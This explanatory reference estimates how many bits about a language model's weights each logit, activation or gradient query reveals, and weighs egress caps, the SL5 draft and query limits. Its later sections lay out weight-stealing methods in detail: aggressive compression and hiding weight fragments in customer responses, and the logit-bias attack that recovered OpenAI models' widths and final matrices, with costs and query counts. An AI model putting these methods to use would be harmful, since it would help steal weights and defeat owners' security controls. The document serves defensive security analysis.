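# Measuring how many bits about a model's weights each internal-access query reveals

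## Queries, weights and bits

A large language model consists of a fixed procedure and a very long list of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run, alter or copy the model, so companies that sell access to their strongest models tend to keep the weights on their own servers and send customers only text. Researchers who study how these models work often need numbers that arise inside the model while it processes an input. A request for these numbers is called an internal-access query. It returns logits, activations or gradients, which are explained below, while the weights stay with their owner.

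The server computes every such answer from the secret weights, so every answer may reveal something about them. Information theory measures how much in bits. An owner who knew how many bits each query revealed could cap the total, setting a leakage budget, and let researchers work freely within it. Whether anyone can obtain such figures, and whether they would justify limits on research, depends on what each query returns and on what "bits about the weights" means.

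### One token through a transformer

Nearly all large language models use the transformer design. All worked calculations use Llama 3 70B, which Meta released on April 18, 2024, because its dimensions are public and anyone can check the arithmetic. Its weights can be downloaded under a licence, so they are not secret, and the model is old by late 2026. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard transformer with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a feed-forward width of 28,672.

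The software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The vocabulary contains 128,256 tokens, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In the prompt "The capital of France is", the last token is "is". The server looks up its row in the embedding matrix, a table of weights with a row of 8,192 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. That row is the starting value of the position's residual stream, the vector that every layer reads and adds to.

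Each layer makes two additions. Its attention block compares the position with itself and the earlier ones and adds a weighted mixture of what it finds there, which is how information about "France" reaches the final token. Its feed-forward block multiplies the vector by weight matrices to produce 28,672 intermediate numbers, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, call neuron activations. A further matrix brings these back down to 8,192 numbers, and the block adds them to the stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) has the whole step in one line, with h for the residual stream, a for the attention block's contribution and f for the feed-forward block's:

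hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

After the 80th layer, the server rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of 8,192 weights for each vocabulary token. This produces 128,256 scores, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one, and the server draws the next token, ideally "Paris", from those probabilities.

An internal-access query stops this process at some point and copies out the numbers. A request for logits may return all 128,256 scores, only the highest few, or only those for tokens the researcher names. A request for activations returns intermediate numbers, such as the residual stream after layer 40 or the neuron activations in one feed-forward block.

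Gradients take a second computation, which runs backwards through the layers from an output the researcher picks, such as the logit for "Paris". The input gradient gives the rate at which that logit would change with each number in the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. Ferrando and colleagues describe it as the model's sensitivity to each element of the input. The weight gradient gives the rate at which an output, or a loss that measures prediction error, would change with each weight, so a complete weight gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. Developers use weight gradients in training to decide how to adjust the weights, but a researcher's query returns the gradient and leaves the weights unchanged.

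### Why researchers ask and owners hold back

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers about the access they needed. Twenty-five of the papers dealt with interpretability, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its outputs. Fourteen of those studied models built by the researchers' own organisation, nine studied open models and two combined several routes. None relied only on a company's API, the interface through which outsiders send queries. The sample ends in April 2023 and started from the publications of five AI organisations, so it probably overstates how much work happens inside companies. But seven of the interviewed researchers, all academics, also said that access often decides whether a project goes ahead. Open models were not always a substitute, because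 some of the behaviour people wanted to study appeared only in the largest systems.

Owners withhold the weights partly for commercial reasons and partly because they fear misuse. Anyone with a published weight file can also run the model without the server's safeguards. Bucknall and Trager propose "structured access" as a compromise, a term they take from Toby Shevlane. Under his definition, it is meant to keep users from doing harm with a system and to keep them from escaping the restrictions by "modifying or reproducing the system". Queries that leak information about the weights could undermine the second aim.

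Bucknall and Trager's list of access types treats viewing a model's weights as a separate permission from viewing its activations or gradients, so an owner can refuse the first and grant the others. The separation is only partial, because activations and gradients are functions of the weights, and enough of them might determine the weights. Published extraction attacks have exploited this to reconstruct the weights, or an equivalent model, from query responses. Leakage is an attempt to measure how many bits about the weights each query reveals.

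### Entropy, mutual information and leakage

Entropy measures how uncertain somebody is about an unknown quantity. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)) bits.

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a variable with sixteen equally likely values has 4 bits, and one whose value is certain has 0 bits. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. The mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from learning Y. It is symmetric, so learning X reduces uncertainty about Y by the same average amount.

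Security researchers have used these quantities for decades to measure what a program discloses about its secret inputs. Malacaria (2011), in *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information*, defines leakage as the attacker's uncertainty about the secret before an observation minus the uncertainty after it. Write θ for a model's weights, x for a query and Z for the response. The leakage is then

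I(Z;θ|x) = H(θ|x) − H(θ|Z,x).

The probabilities in this formula describe what the recipient knows about the weights. The weights are fixed numbers, and an engineer at the company who can read them learns nothing about them from a response. An outsider also already knows something, perhaps the architecture or the weights of a related open model, and the formula measures only what the response adds to that knowledge.

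Suppose the secret is a single 4-bit weight with sixteen possible values, eight negative and eight positive, and the recipient thinks them equally likely. The recipient starts with 4 bits of uncertainty. A response that gives only the weight's sign leaves eight possible values, or 3 bits of uncertainty, so it leaks 1 bit. Asking the same question again leaks nothing. If the recipient had already been 90% confident that the weight was positive, because a related open model has a positive weight in the same place, the response would have leaked only 0.47 bits on average.

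Yasuoka and Terauchi (2011), in *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow*, give an example closer to ordinary computing. A login program checks one guess at a 2-bit password whose four possible values are equally likely. It leaks 0.811 bits, whereas a program that prints the password leaks 2. The login program's yes-or-no reply leaks less than one bit on average because "no" is more likely and rules out only one of the four values, although a "yes" reveals the whole password.

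### What limits the leakage

A response cannot leak more information than the recipient was missing, because uncertainty cannot fall below zero. If the server printed a 4-bit weight in a 32-bit field, the recipient would receive 32 bits but learn at most 4.

There is a second ceiling, which comes from the symmetry of mutual information. The leakage also equals

I(Z;θ|x) = H(Z|x) − H(Z|θ,x),

and this cannot exceed H(Z|x), the recipient's uncertainty about what the response will be. A response of n bits has at most 2ⁿ possible values, and the entropy of a choice among 2ⁿ values is at most n. Leakage therefore never exceeds the response size, whatever the recipient believes about the weights and however much computing power they have. The sign of a weight fits into one bit and cannot leak two.

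Many internal-access queries are deterministic, meaning that the same weights and query always yield the same response. Anyone who knew the weights could then work out the response exactly, so H(Z|θ,x) is zero and the leakage equals H(Z|x), the recipient's uncertainty about the response. Malacaria proves this equality for deterministic programs in general.

This reduces a question about billions of hidden weights to a question about how well the recipient could have predicted one answer. A researcher who can already predict the logits after "The capital of France is" to the last digit learns nothing from receiving them, however long the response is. A related open model might predict the first two digits of every logit but none of the rest, in which case the unpredicted digits count in full. Randomness in the server's replies reduces the leakage. If the server randomly flipped the sign of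 the 4-bit weight in one reply out of ten, the leakage would drop from 1 bit to 0.53 bits.

Calculations that the recipient performs afterwards cannot raise the total, since they use nothing secret. The same holds for processing on the server, as long as the server uses only the response and no further secrets. For example, probabilities that the server computes from logits leak no more than the logits do. But logits may leak more than the final residual stream, because the server computes them from it using the unembedding matrix, which is itself part of the secret.

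Mutual information is also an average, and an owner may worry more about a small chance of losing everything than about a small leak every time. Malacaria discusses two programs that Geoffrey Smith devised to show the difference. One prints the whole secret if its last three bits are zero and otherwise prints 1. The other always prints the last five bits. For a 32-bit secret with all values equally likely, the first leaks about 4.2 bits and the second leaks 5, by a calculation made for this reference. Yet the first program reveals the whole secret in one case out of eight, while the second always leaves 27 bits to guess. Malacaria objects that this comparison assumes equally likely secrets, and that other distributions reverse it. Both points apply to weights, because a budget in bits limits only the average loss, and that average depends on a distribution somebody has to choose.

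The exact figure is also hard to compute, even with the distribution settled. Yasuoka and Terauchi prove that checking whether a program's leakage stays below a given number of bits is PP-hard, even for programs with no loops and only true-or-false variables. Theorists believe this makes it strictly harder than checking whether the program leaks anything at all. This is a worst-case result, so it does not rule out good bounds for a particular model, but it suggests that any figure for a 70-billion-weight network will have to be a bound or an estimate.

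### The example model in bits

The recipient's uncertainty about the weights cannot exceed the size of the file that holds them. For the example model, we can calculate that size from the published dimensions. Each layer has four attention matrices. Two are 8,192 by 8,192, and the other two are 8,192 by 1,024 because the model's 64 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values. Each layer also has three feed-forward matrices of 8,192 by 28,672. The embedding and unembedding matrices are separate, and each has a row for every vocabulary token. The table gives the totals, calculated for this reference at 16 bits per weight.

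| Part of the model | Weights (billions) | Stored bits (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding matrix | 1.05 | 17 |
| Attention blocks, 80 layers | 12.08 | 193 |
| Feed-forward blocks, 80 layers | 56.37 | 902 |
| Unembedding matrix | 1.05 | 17 |
| Whole model | 70.55 | 1,129 |

The rescaling steps add about 1.3 million weights, too few to change the rounded total. The whole file is about 1.13 trillion bits, or 141.1 gigabytes. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, report 141.11 gigabytes for Llama 3.3 70B, a later model with the same dimensions, so the count appears to leave nothing out. Four fifths of the weights are in the feed-forward blocks. The unembedding matrix, the last step between the residual stream and the logits, holds 1.5%.

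### Stored bits and needed bits

The model occupies 1.13 trillion bits on disk. A thief could manage with fewer for several reasons, some of which reduce the number much more than others.

The first is wasteful storage. The usual 16-bit format, bfloat16, uses one bit for a number's sign, eight for its exponent (the order of magnitude) and seven for its mantissa (the digits). Trained weights cluster in a few orders of magnitude, so most of the exponent is predictable, and Zhang and colleagues stored exact copies of models in about 11 bits per weight. Anyone who knows how trained weights usually look therefore starts with about five fewer bits of uncertainty per weight.

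Different weight settings can also compute the same function. He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato (2024), in *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs*, point out that shuffling the neurons in a feed-forward layer and rearranging the next set of weights to match leaves the output unchanged. If C settings are equivalent and equally likely, a description of one particular setting uses log₂ C bits to specify which of them it is. In the example model, each layer allows 28,672 factorial orderings of its neurons. By a calculation made for this reference, this amounts to about 383,000 bits per layer and 31 million for the whole model, which is less than 1/30,000 of the file. He and colleagues obtained larger savings from rotations, but only in models that a pruning method had first altered, because standard transformers lack those symmetries.

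The number of bits needed falls much further if the copy need not be exact. Developers routinely round weights to 8 or 4 bits, and Galicer, Nikulin and Branch explain in *Unweight* that different 16-bit values can then become the same 4-bit number. At 4 bits per weight, the example model would need about 282 billion bits, a quarter of the original file. Zhang and colleagues cite human ratings in which an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B scored 1277 on coding, against 1293 for the original. Many users would accept that loss, and presumably a thief would too. Quality declines over a range of bit counts, so there is no sharp threshold at which a copy becomes usable.

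How serious a leak looks depends on what size it is compared with. A hypothetical leak of 100 billion bits is 9% of the stored file but 35% of the 4-bit version. Even the second figure is hard to interpret, because mutual information counts every bit equally. The last bit of a weight's mantissa, which rounding would discard anyway, counts as much as its sign.

A competitor may not need the weights. It could instead build a functional copy, which is a different model, perhaps of a different size and design, trained to behave like the target. It can do this without learning the value of any weight in the original, and neither the 1.13 trillion stored bits nor the smaller figures measure how much it has to learn.

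### Four views of a leakage budget

An owner deciding how much access to grant can assume that every bit sent out reveals a bit about the weights, and cap the total response size. This is safe whatever the recipient already knows. The owner can instead set limits well below the number of queries that published extraction attacks needed, or estimate the leakage with statistical models of how much of each response the recipient could have predicted. Another view is that bits about the weights are the wrong thing to count, because the owner stands to lose control over what the model can do, and a functional copy takes that control away even if the weights stay secret.

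## The case for capping every bit sent out

An owner who caps the total response size limits the leakage from any extraction attack, including unpublished ones, without having to know anything about them. A response cannot leak more bits than it contains, so the total leakage is at most the sum of the response sizes. If a researcher receives 1,000 responses of 2 million bits each, the leakage is at most 2 billion bits.

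The cap also deals with a weakness of mutual information, which limits only the average loss. Responses totalling N bits can take at most 2ᴺ different values, so the recipient can end up with at most 2ᴺ different best guesses at the secret. It follows that

P(correct guess after the responses) ≤ 2ᴺ × P(correct guess before).

For a 32-bit secret with all values equally likely, a 5-bit response raises the chance of guessing it in one try from 1 in 2³² to at most 1 in 2²⁷. Smith's program that occasionally prints the whole secret leaks 4.2 bits on average, so it would fit within a leakage budget of 5 bits, but it would break a 5-bit cap on response size because its response has to be long enough to hold the secret.

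The bound holds only if the owner counts everything the recipient can observe, including error messages and the timing of replies. But much of its appeal is that a security engineer can enforce it at the network cable without understanding the model.

### From upload limits to a draft standard

The idea comes from work on exfiltration, in which an intruder copies the weights out of a data centre over its network. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed limiting how much data could leave the servers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026) illustrates the proposal with a single wire that carries at most 100 gigabytes a day out of a machine. Even an intruder with complete control of the machine cannot remove more than that. Such a limit would help protect weights because weight files are very large, but it would not protect small files such as emails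 or source code. But customers' answers leave by the same wire, so the owner cannot set the limit below the volume of legitimate traffic.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among the protections for its new model, Claude Opus 4. These controls limit the rate at which data leaves the systems that hold the weights, and security software can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the controls more experimental than the company's other security measures. Neither the announcement nor the report gives a figure for the limit. Anthropic expected to lower it over time until an intruder would struggle to remove the weights before somebody noticed. It designed the model's protections against criminals, corporate spies and insiders without access to the weights, but not against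 states that specifically target the company.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is meant to defend against those states. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the term a 2024 RAND Corporation report uses for defences that could plausibly stop the most capable attackers in the world. The preliminary draft, dated March 2026, requires the weights to stay on isolated networks called Weight Enclaves. Hardware caps the flow of data out of each enclave, so the limit holds even if every other defence fails and nobody detects the theft. Larger transfers must leave on encrypted physical media.

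The draft doesn't give a number for the cap either. It recommends calibrating the cap to the size of the model and the threat the organisation faces, and lists the thresholds among its open questions. It also states that the whole approach assumes protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". Where this is false, the owner needs other controls. Interpretability work takes place inside the enclave with the weights, and the draft recommends processing bulky results there and sending out only what people need.

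Anthropic's controls and the SL5 cap both limit how fast data can leave, and a patient thief can defeat any such limit. At one gigabyte a day, a thief would have the whole example model in 141 days. That may be good enough for a company that expects to catch the intruder or replace the model sooner. But a researcher with permission to query the model may stay for years, and nobody is trying to catch them. A leakage budget for researchers therefore has to cap the running total of bits leaked.

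### The example model under a cap

The obvious comparison for such a total is the size of the weight file, which is 1.13 trillion bits for the example model. The table shows how many tokens' worth of each kind of response would equal that size. All the figures were calculated for this report, at 16 bits per logit or activation.

| Response | Bits per token | Tokens needed to equal the weight file |
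|---|---|---|
| Generated text | 17 | 66 billion |
| Residual stream after one layer | 131,072 | 8.6 million |
| All 128,256 logits | 2.1 million | 550,000 |
| Residual stream after each of the 80 layers | 10.5 million | 107,700 |
| Neuron activations in all 80 layers | 36.7 million | 30,800 |

A generated token takes 17 bits, enough to identify one entry in the vocabulary. The text of about 660,000 short books, at 100,000 tokens each, would be as large as the weight file. The residual streams for one such book are nearly that large. An input gradient has 8,192 numbers for each prompt token, so it uses as much of the cap as one residual stream. At 16 bits per number, a complete weight gradient is the same size as the file, so the first request for one would use up the entire cap.

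A prudent owner would set the cap well below the full file size, which would reduce the figures in the last column in proportion. A cap of 1% of the file size would allow full logits for about 5,500 tokens, or roughly eight pages of text.

Even a low cap may not protect every part of a model. The unembedding matrix takes up 17 billion bits, and a cap at 10% of the file is more than six times that. The problem is worse for a company that has privately adapted a public model, because only the adaptation is secret. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* considers adapters, which are small sets of added weights, of 10 to 200 megabytes. A link that carries a gigabyte a day could send out a 100-megabyte adapter in 2.4 hours.

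### Compressing the weights

A thief can also compress the weights before sending them. Developers already round weights to 4 bits, but they need the compressed model to run quickly. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief doesn't need that speed. The thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with further training on public text, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

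Brown and colleagues tried this on two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. They compressed each to three sizes, repaired the results, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | uncompressed | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 |
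| | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | uncompressed | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points on the exam at 1.15 bits per weight, about a fourteenth of the usual 16 bits. The exam score doesn't reflect all of the damage. The same copy's prediction error on web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about a third (as a geometric average). The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits. A thief would have ended up with a weaker model than the uncompressed 1.5B model, which anyone can download. This may be partly because Brown and colleagues repaired the larger model with 50 million tokens of training and the smaller one with a billion.

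Their most alarming figure is for the example model, Llama 3 70B, which they suggest might be compressible to 0.1 bits per weight, or less than a gigabyte in total. But they measured only the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights, and did not test whether the compressed model still works. This is weak evidence because trained weights tend to be close to zero, so replacing them all with zeros would also produce a small squared difference.

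These results lower the threshold that a cap has to stay under. If the example model still worked at 1.15 bits per weight, a usable copy would take 81 billion bits. Full logits for about 40,000 tokens would match it in size, compared with 550,000 tokens for the stored file. At 0.1 bits per weight, about 3,400 tokens would match it. Choosing a safe total therefore requires a theory of attacks, even though the bound on leakage does not, because the safe total depends on how small somebody can make a useful copy. Owners can do little to stop that size from falling. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, it became only 3–10% harder to compress.

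Brown and colleagues also estimate how long a theft would take. Their intruder has taken over a server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary responses to fake customer accounts. The time in days is

T = M × c / (E × N × s),

where M is the model's size in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the number of bits each account receives per day, N the number of accounts and s the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. They assume a model of 1.8 trillion weights, up to 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of up to one tenth. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, the upper figures give 6,000 days for the uncompressed model and 188 days after 32-fold compression, by a calculation made for this reference. With a 0.1% risk of detection each day, the chance of success rises from about 0.25% to 83%.

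Adding one image a day per account cuts the two times to 118 days and less than 4 days, so the kind of data that leaves the server matters at least as much as compression. In the example model, the residual streams for one token across all 80 layers total 10.5 million bits, nearly as much as the 12 million that Brown and colleagues allow for an image.

### Compressing the text

Owners can use compression too. By compressing legitimate answers, they can tighten the limit without turning customers away. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested how far such compression could go in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026).

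Their lossless method requires the same small public model on both sides of the boundary. A token to which that model gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to send, so predictable words take very few. On logs of real chatbot conversations, the method reduced text to 0.18 of its original size, and to 0.09 after they tuned the small model to the topic. At the second ratio, a 17-bit token in the example model would take about 1.5 bits. On competition mathematics, asking the large model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compression lowered the ratio to between 0.034 and 0.039, though the customer then receives the rewrite instead of the original answer.

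The most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model drafts a solution and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it, a large model answers them, and the small model revises its draft. Only the ten answers have to leave the protected server, which makes the response 0.0006 to 0.0037 of its normal size. Depending on the benchmark, the small model then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems it had failed but a stronger model could solve.

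That range overstates how well the method works, because the large model was given the correct solution before it answered. Much of the improvement also came from the questioning itself. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the small model recovered 7.9% of such problems with the large model's help and 6.5% when it answered its own questions.

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* converts these ratios into time. Suppose a company sends out one terabyte of text a day and its best model is also one terabyte. An intruder using the whole link could copy the model out in a day. Lossless compression of the legitimate text would extend this to 10 days, and rewriting would extend it to 20. The question method would extend it to 250 days if it always worked, but it sometimes fails. Both terabyte figures are rough guesses, and a reader who replied to the post put each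 between one and ten terabytes. Another reader objected that somebody would notice if every customer's request failed for 24 hours, so a real intruder could use only part of the link.

The thief can offset the owner's compression of text by compressing the weights. Compressing the text tenfold extends the theft to ten days, but compressing the weights fourteenfold shortens it to less than one. Rinberg and colleagues expect the owner to keep an advantage because weights are generally harder to compress than text. This is true of exact copies, which still need about 11 of the original 16 bits per weight, but it is less clear if the thief will accept a damaged model.

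### A compromised server and an honest one

All these limits assume that the intruder controls the server and can therefore read the weights directly and choose how to pack them into the outgoing data. Except for the bits needed to make the traffic look normal, every outgoing bit can carry one bit of the best available compressed copy of the weights. Response size is then close to the amount of information actually leaked, and it is hard to think of a better quantity to cap.

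Owners can narrow this channel by re-running prompts on a trusted machine and checking the answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) estimate that this could slow a theft more than 200-fold, although they exclude cases where a model reveals its weights through its intended behaviour. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) add in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that such checks cannot close the channel and that small secrets may still get through.

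Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues exclude the case of a researcher who sends internal-access queries to an honest server, one that runs the owner's code and returns exactly what the query calls for. The researcher can choose the prompt and the layer, but cannot tell the server to write the next million weights into the reply. The response reveals information about the weights only through the model's ordinary computation, which is often a very inefficient way to encode them.

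Repetition is the simplest example. If a researcher requests the residual stream after layer 40 a hundred times for the same token in the same prompt, the responses use 13.1 million bits of the cap, but the last 99 leak nothing if the server is deterministic. Responses to different queries can also overlap, and logit vectors overlap heavily. Random draws in generated text and anything the recipient could already predict also count toward the cap without adding to the leakage.

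For large requests, we can calculate a minimum overcount. Full logits for 10 million tokens amount to 20.5 trillion bits, about 18 times the size of the weight file. Nobody can learn more about the weights than the file contains, so at least 94% of those bits cannot be leakage. For smaller requests, we can't tell from the response size how far below the cap the true leakage is. An owner who relies on the cap will never underestimate the leakage, but may reject a lot of research that would have revealed very little.

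Researchers' bits are worth counting even when the researchers are trustworthy, because their traffic gives an intruder more room to hide data. Residual streams from all 80 layers for a million tokens take up 1.3 terabytes, more than the terabyte that Rinberg's post assumes for a large company's entire daily text output. To let such a request through in a day, the owner would have to raise the outbound limit for everything on that link, including anything an intruder had hidden there.

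The SL5 draft avoids this by keeping interpretability work inside the enclave, but that changes what an outside researcher can do. Code that runs next to the weights can read them, and a malicious program could return them disguised as summary statistics. The program's author would choose the encoding, as an intruder does. Thiergart and colleagues require all code in the enclave to be tested and cryptographically signed. They also warn that someone could smuggle data out by combining individually approved operations, and that current hardware has no mechanism to prevent this.

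A cap on response size suits this arrangement. If an experiment returns a table of 1,000 numbers at 16 bits each, even a malicious program can send out no more than 16,000 bits, or about one part in 70 million of the example model's file. The owner could allow thousands of such experiments. For researchers who need the raw activations on their own machines, a fraction of one token's activations would use up the same allowance.

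## The case for limits based on attack query counts: labels and logits

A cap on response size counts every outgoing bit as a bit about the weights, even though many of the bits a researcher gets from an honest server reveal nothing new. The owner could instead set the limit at a small fraction of the fewest queries that any published extraction attack has needed. Cryptographers choose key lengths in a similar way, by estimating how much computation the best known attack would need and adding a margin. Query limits set this way rest on evidence about what people can decode, but an unpublished attack could defeat them.

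### One number per unknown

The earliest useful counts come from models much simpler than a transformer. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied the prediction services that companies such as Amazon and Google sold at the time. Many of these services offered logistic regression, which takes a list x of d numbers about a case and returns a probability:

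f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)).

The secret is the d weights in w and the constant β. Rearranging the formula gives ln(f / (1 − f)) = w·x + β, which is a linear equation in the unknowns. Each answer supplies one equation, so d + 1 sufficiently varied queries determine all the unknowns. On the models that Tramèr and colleagues trained as targets, this took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion.

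This suggests a rule of about one returned number per unknown, though the rule is only approximate for more complicated models. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, reports that equation-solving attacks need one to four queries per parameter, depending on the type of model. For a small neural network with 2,225 unknowns, Tramèr and colleagues used 11,125 queries to reach 99.96% agreement on test data. Each query returned five probabilities, so they received 25 numbers per unknown.

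The services could have withheld the probabilities and returned only a label, such as "approve" or "reject". Tramèr and colleagues found that this slowed the attacks without stopping them. For two-class models, the average number of queries rose from 41 to about 2,050. But a two-way label contains one bit, whereas a probability might be returned as a 64-bit number. On that assumption, by this report's own calculation, the attack with probabilities received about 2,600 bits and the attack with labels about 2,050. The bit counts are similar despite a fiftyfold difference in queries, which is a good reason to express limits in bits.

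An approximate copy can require far fewer numbers than the rule implies. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked a face-recognition model with 412,160 unknowns, and report solving a system with a tenth as many equations as unknowns. Many different settings of the weights would have satisfied those equations, yet the copy's probabilities were off by only about a thousandth. An owner who bases a query limit on the number of queries needed for exact recovery may therefore set it too high.

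At one number per unknown, the example model would require 70.55 billion logits, or about 550,000 complete logit vectors. This estimate is wrong for a different reason, which is that the numbers in a logit vector are not independent of each other.

### Why logits reveal the final matrix

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, turned this dependence into an attack on commercial language models. The last step of a transformer computes the logits as

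z = W g(p),

where g(p) is the final, rescaled residual stream for the prompt p, and W is the unembedding matrix. In the example model g(p) has 8,192 numbers and z has 128,256. Every logit vector is a mixture of the same 8,192 columns of W, with the entries of g(p) as the proportions. All possible logit vectors therefore lie in a subspace of 8,192 dimensions, much as every point on a flat sheet of paper in a room can be located with two numbers although the room has three dimensions.

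Anyone who collects enough logit vectors can measure the dimension of this subspace. If the logit vectors for n different prompts are the columns of a matrix Q, then Q = W H, where the columns of H are the vectors g(p). The rank of Q (its number of linearly independent columns) therefore cannot exceed the model's width h. Carlini and colleagues prove that the rank equals h once the prompts are varied enough, provided W has rank h. For the example model, the 8,193rd logit vector would be a linear combination of the first 8,192.

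Because of rounding errors, no real logit vector is an exact combination of others. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for a sharp drop in the singular values of Q, which measure how much the data vary along each independent direction. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop appeared once they had slightly more than 2,048 vectors. Their estimates were within one of the true width for five of the six open models they tried. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, because eleven of its directions vary so little that they disappear at ordinary numerical precision.

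The same calculation also yields the matrix, with one ambiguity. Take any invertible h × h matrix S. Since

W g(p) = (W S⁻¹)(S g(p)),

a model with final matrix W S⁻¹ gives exactly the same logits as the original if its earlier layers produce S g(p) instead of g(p). Carlini and colleagues prove that earlier layers can always be adjusted in this way, so no number of logit queries can single out W. In real transformers the rescaling steps restrict S to rotations and reflections, but the efficient version of the attack leaves S entirely unknown. That amounts to 67 million undetermined numbers in the example model, or 6.4% of the matrix, by a calculation made for this reference.

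An attacker might be able to resolve the ambiguity, because companies often store weights in 4 or 8 bits, and presumably only one candidate for W would consist entirely of values that the format allows. Carlini and colleagues note that finding it is NP-hard in general, though particular cases may be easier. They also recovered the same width from 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of LLaMA 7B with the same number of queries, so storing weights in fewer bits does not hide the width.

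### The attack on OpenAI's models

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned complete logit vectors. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers raise or lower the scores of up to 300 chosen tokens, using a setting called logit bias. With these two features, a customer could bring any token into the top five and read its score relative to the others. Repeating this for other tokens on the same prompt built up the prompt's whole logit vector.

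With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models that were available on January 1, 2024.

| Model | Width found | Queries for the width | Cost of the width | Cost of the final matrix | Error in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not attempted |
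| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not attempted |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. Recovering the matrices took under 20 million queries for ada and under 40 million for babbage. The last column gives the typical error per weight with the best possible choice of S. On the open models, a randomly initialised matrix would have had an error of about 0.02.

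Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. OpenAI stopped logit bias from influencing the log-probabilities it returned, because the attack is ten times cheaper when a customer can combine the two. By October 2025, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still returned log-probabilities, and only for a few models.

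These companies responded by removing a feature. Carlini and colleagues also considered limiting the number of logit-bias queries per prompt, so that nobody could learn as many logits as the model's width, but they saw several problems with this. If the company derived the threshold from the width, the threshold would reveal the width. The company would also have to record every customer's queries, and pool them across accounts in case one person had several. The last two problems would be much easier to handle in a research programme with a few dozen named participants than in a public API.

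The attack recovers one layer, the final matrix. In LLaMA 65B, which has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, this matrix holds about 0.4% of the weights by our calculation. In the example model, whose vocabulary is four times larger, it holds 1.5%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to a second layer, because the computation before the final matrix is not linear.

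### Bits per query

Carlini and colleagues also measured how accurately several versions of the attack recovered logits. They report the average number of bits the recovered logit shares with the true one, and the average number of queries per logit. The last column of the table, calculated for this report, divides the first figure by the second to give bits per query.

| What the API returns | Method | Bits of precision per logit | Queries per logit | Bits per query |
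|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | Compare four tokens with a reference token | 23.0 | 0.25 | 92 |
| Top five log-probabilities | Solve for five tokens at once | 11.5 | 0.64 | 18 |
| Top log-probability | Compare answers with and without a small bias | 6.1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Chosen token only | Binary search, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Chosen token only | Search over many tokens at once | 15.7 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
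| Chosen token only | The same, with better-balanced queries | 18.0 | 3.7 | 4.9 |

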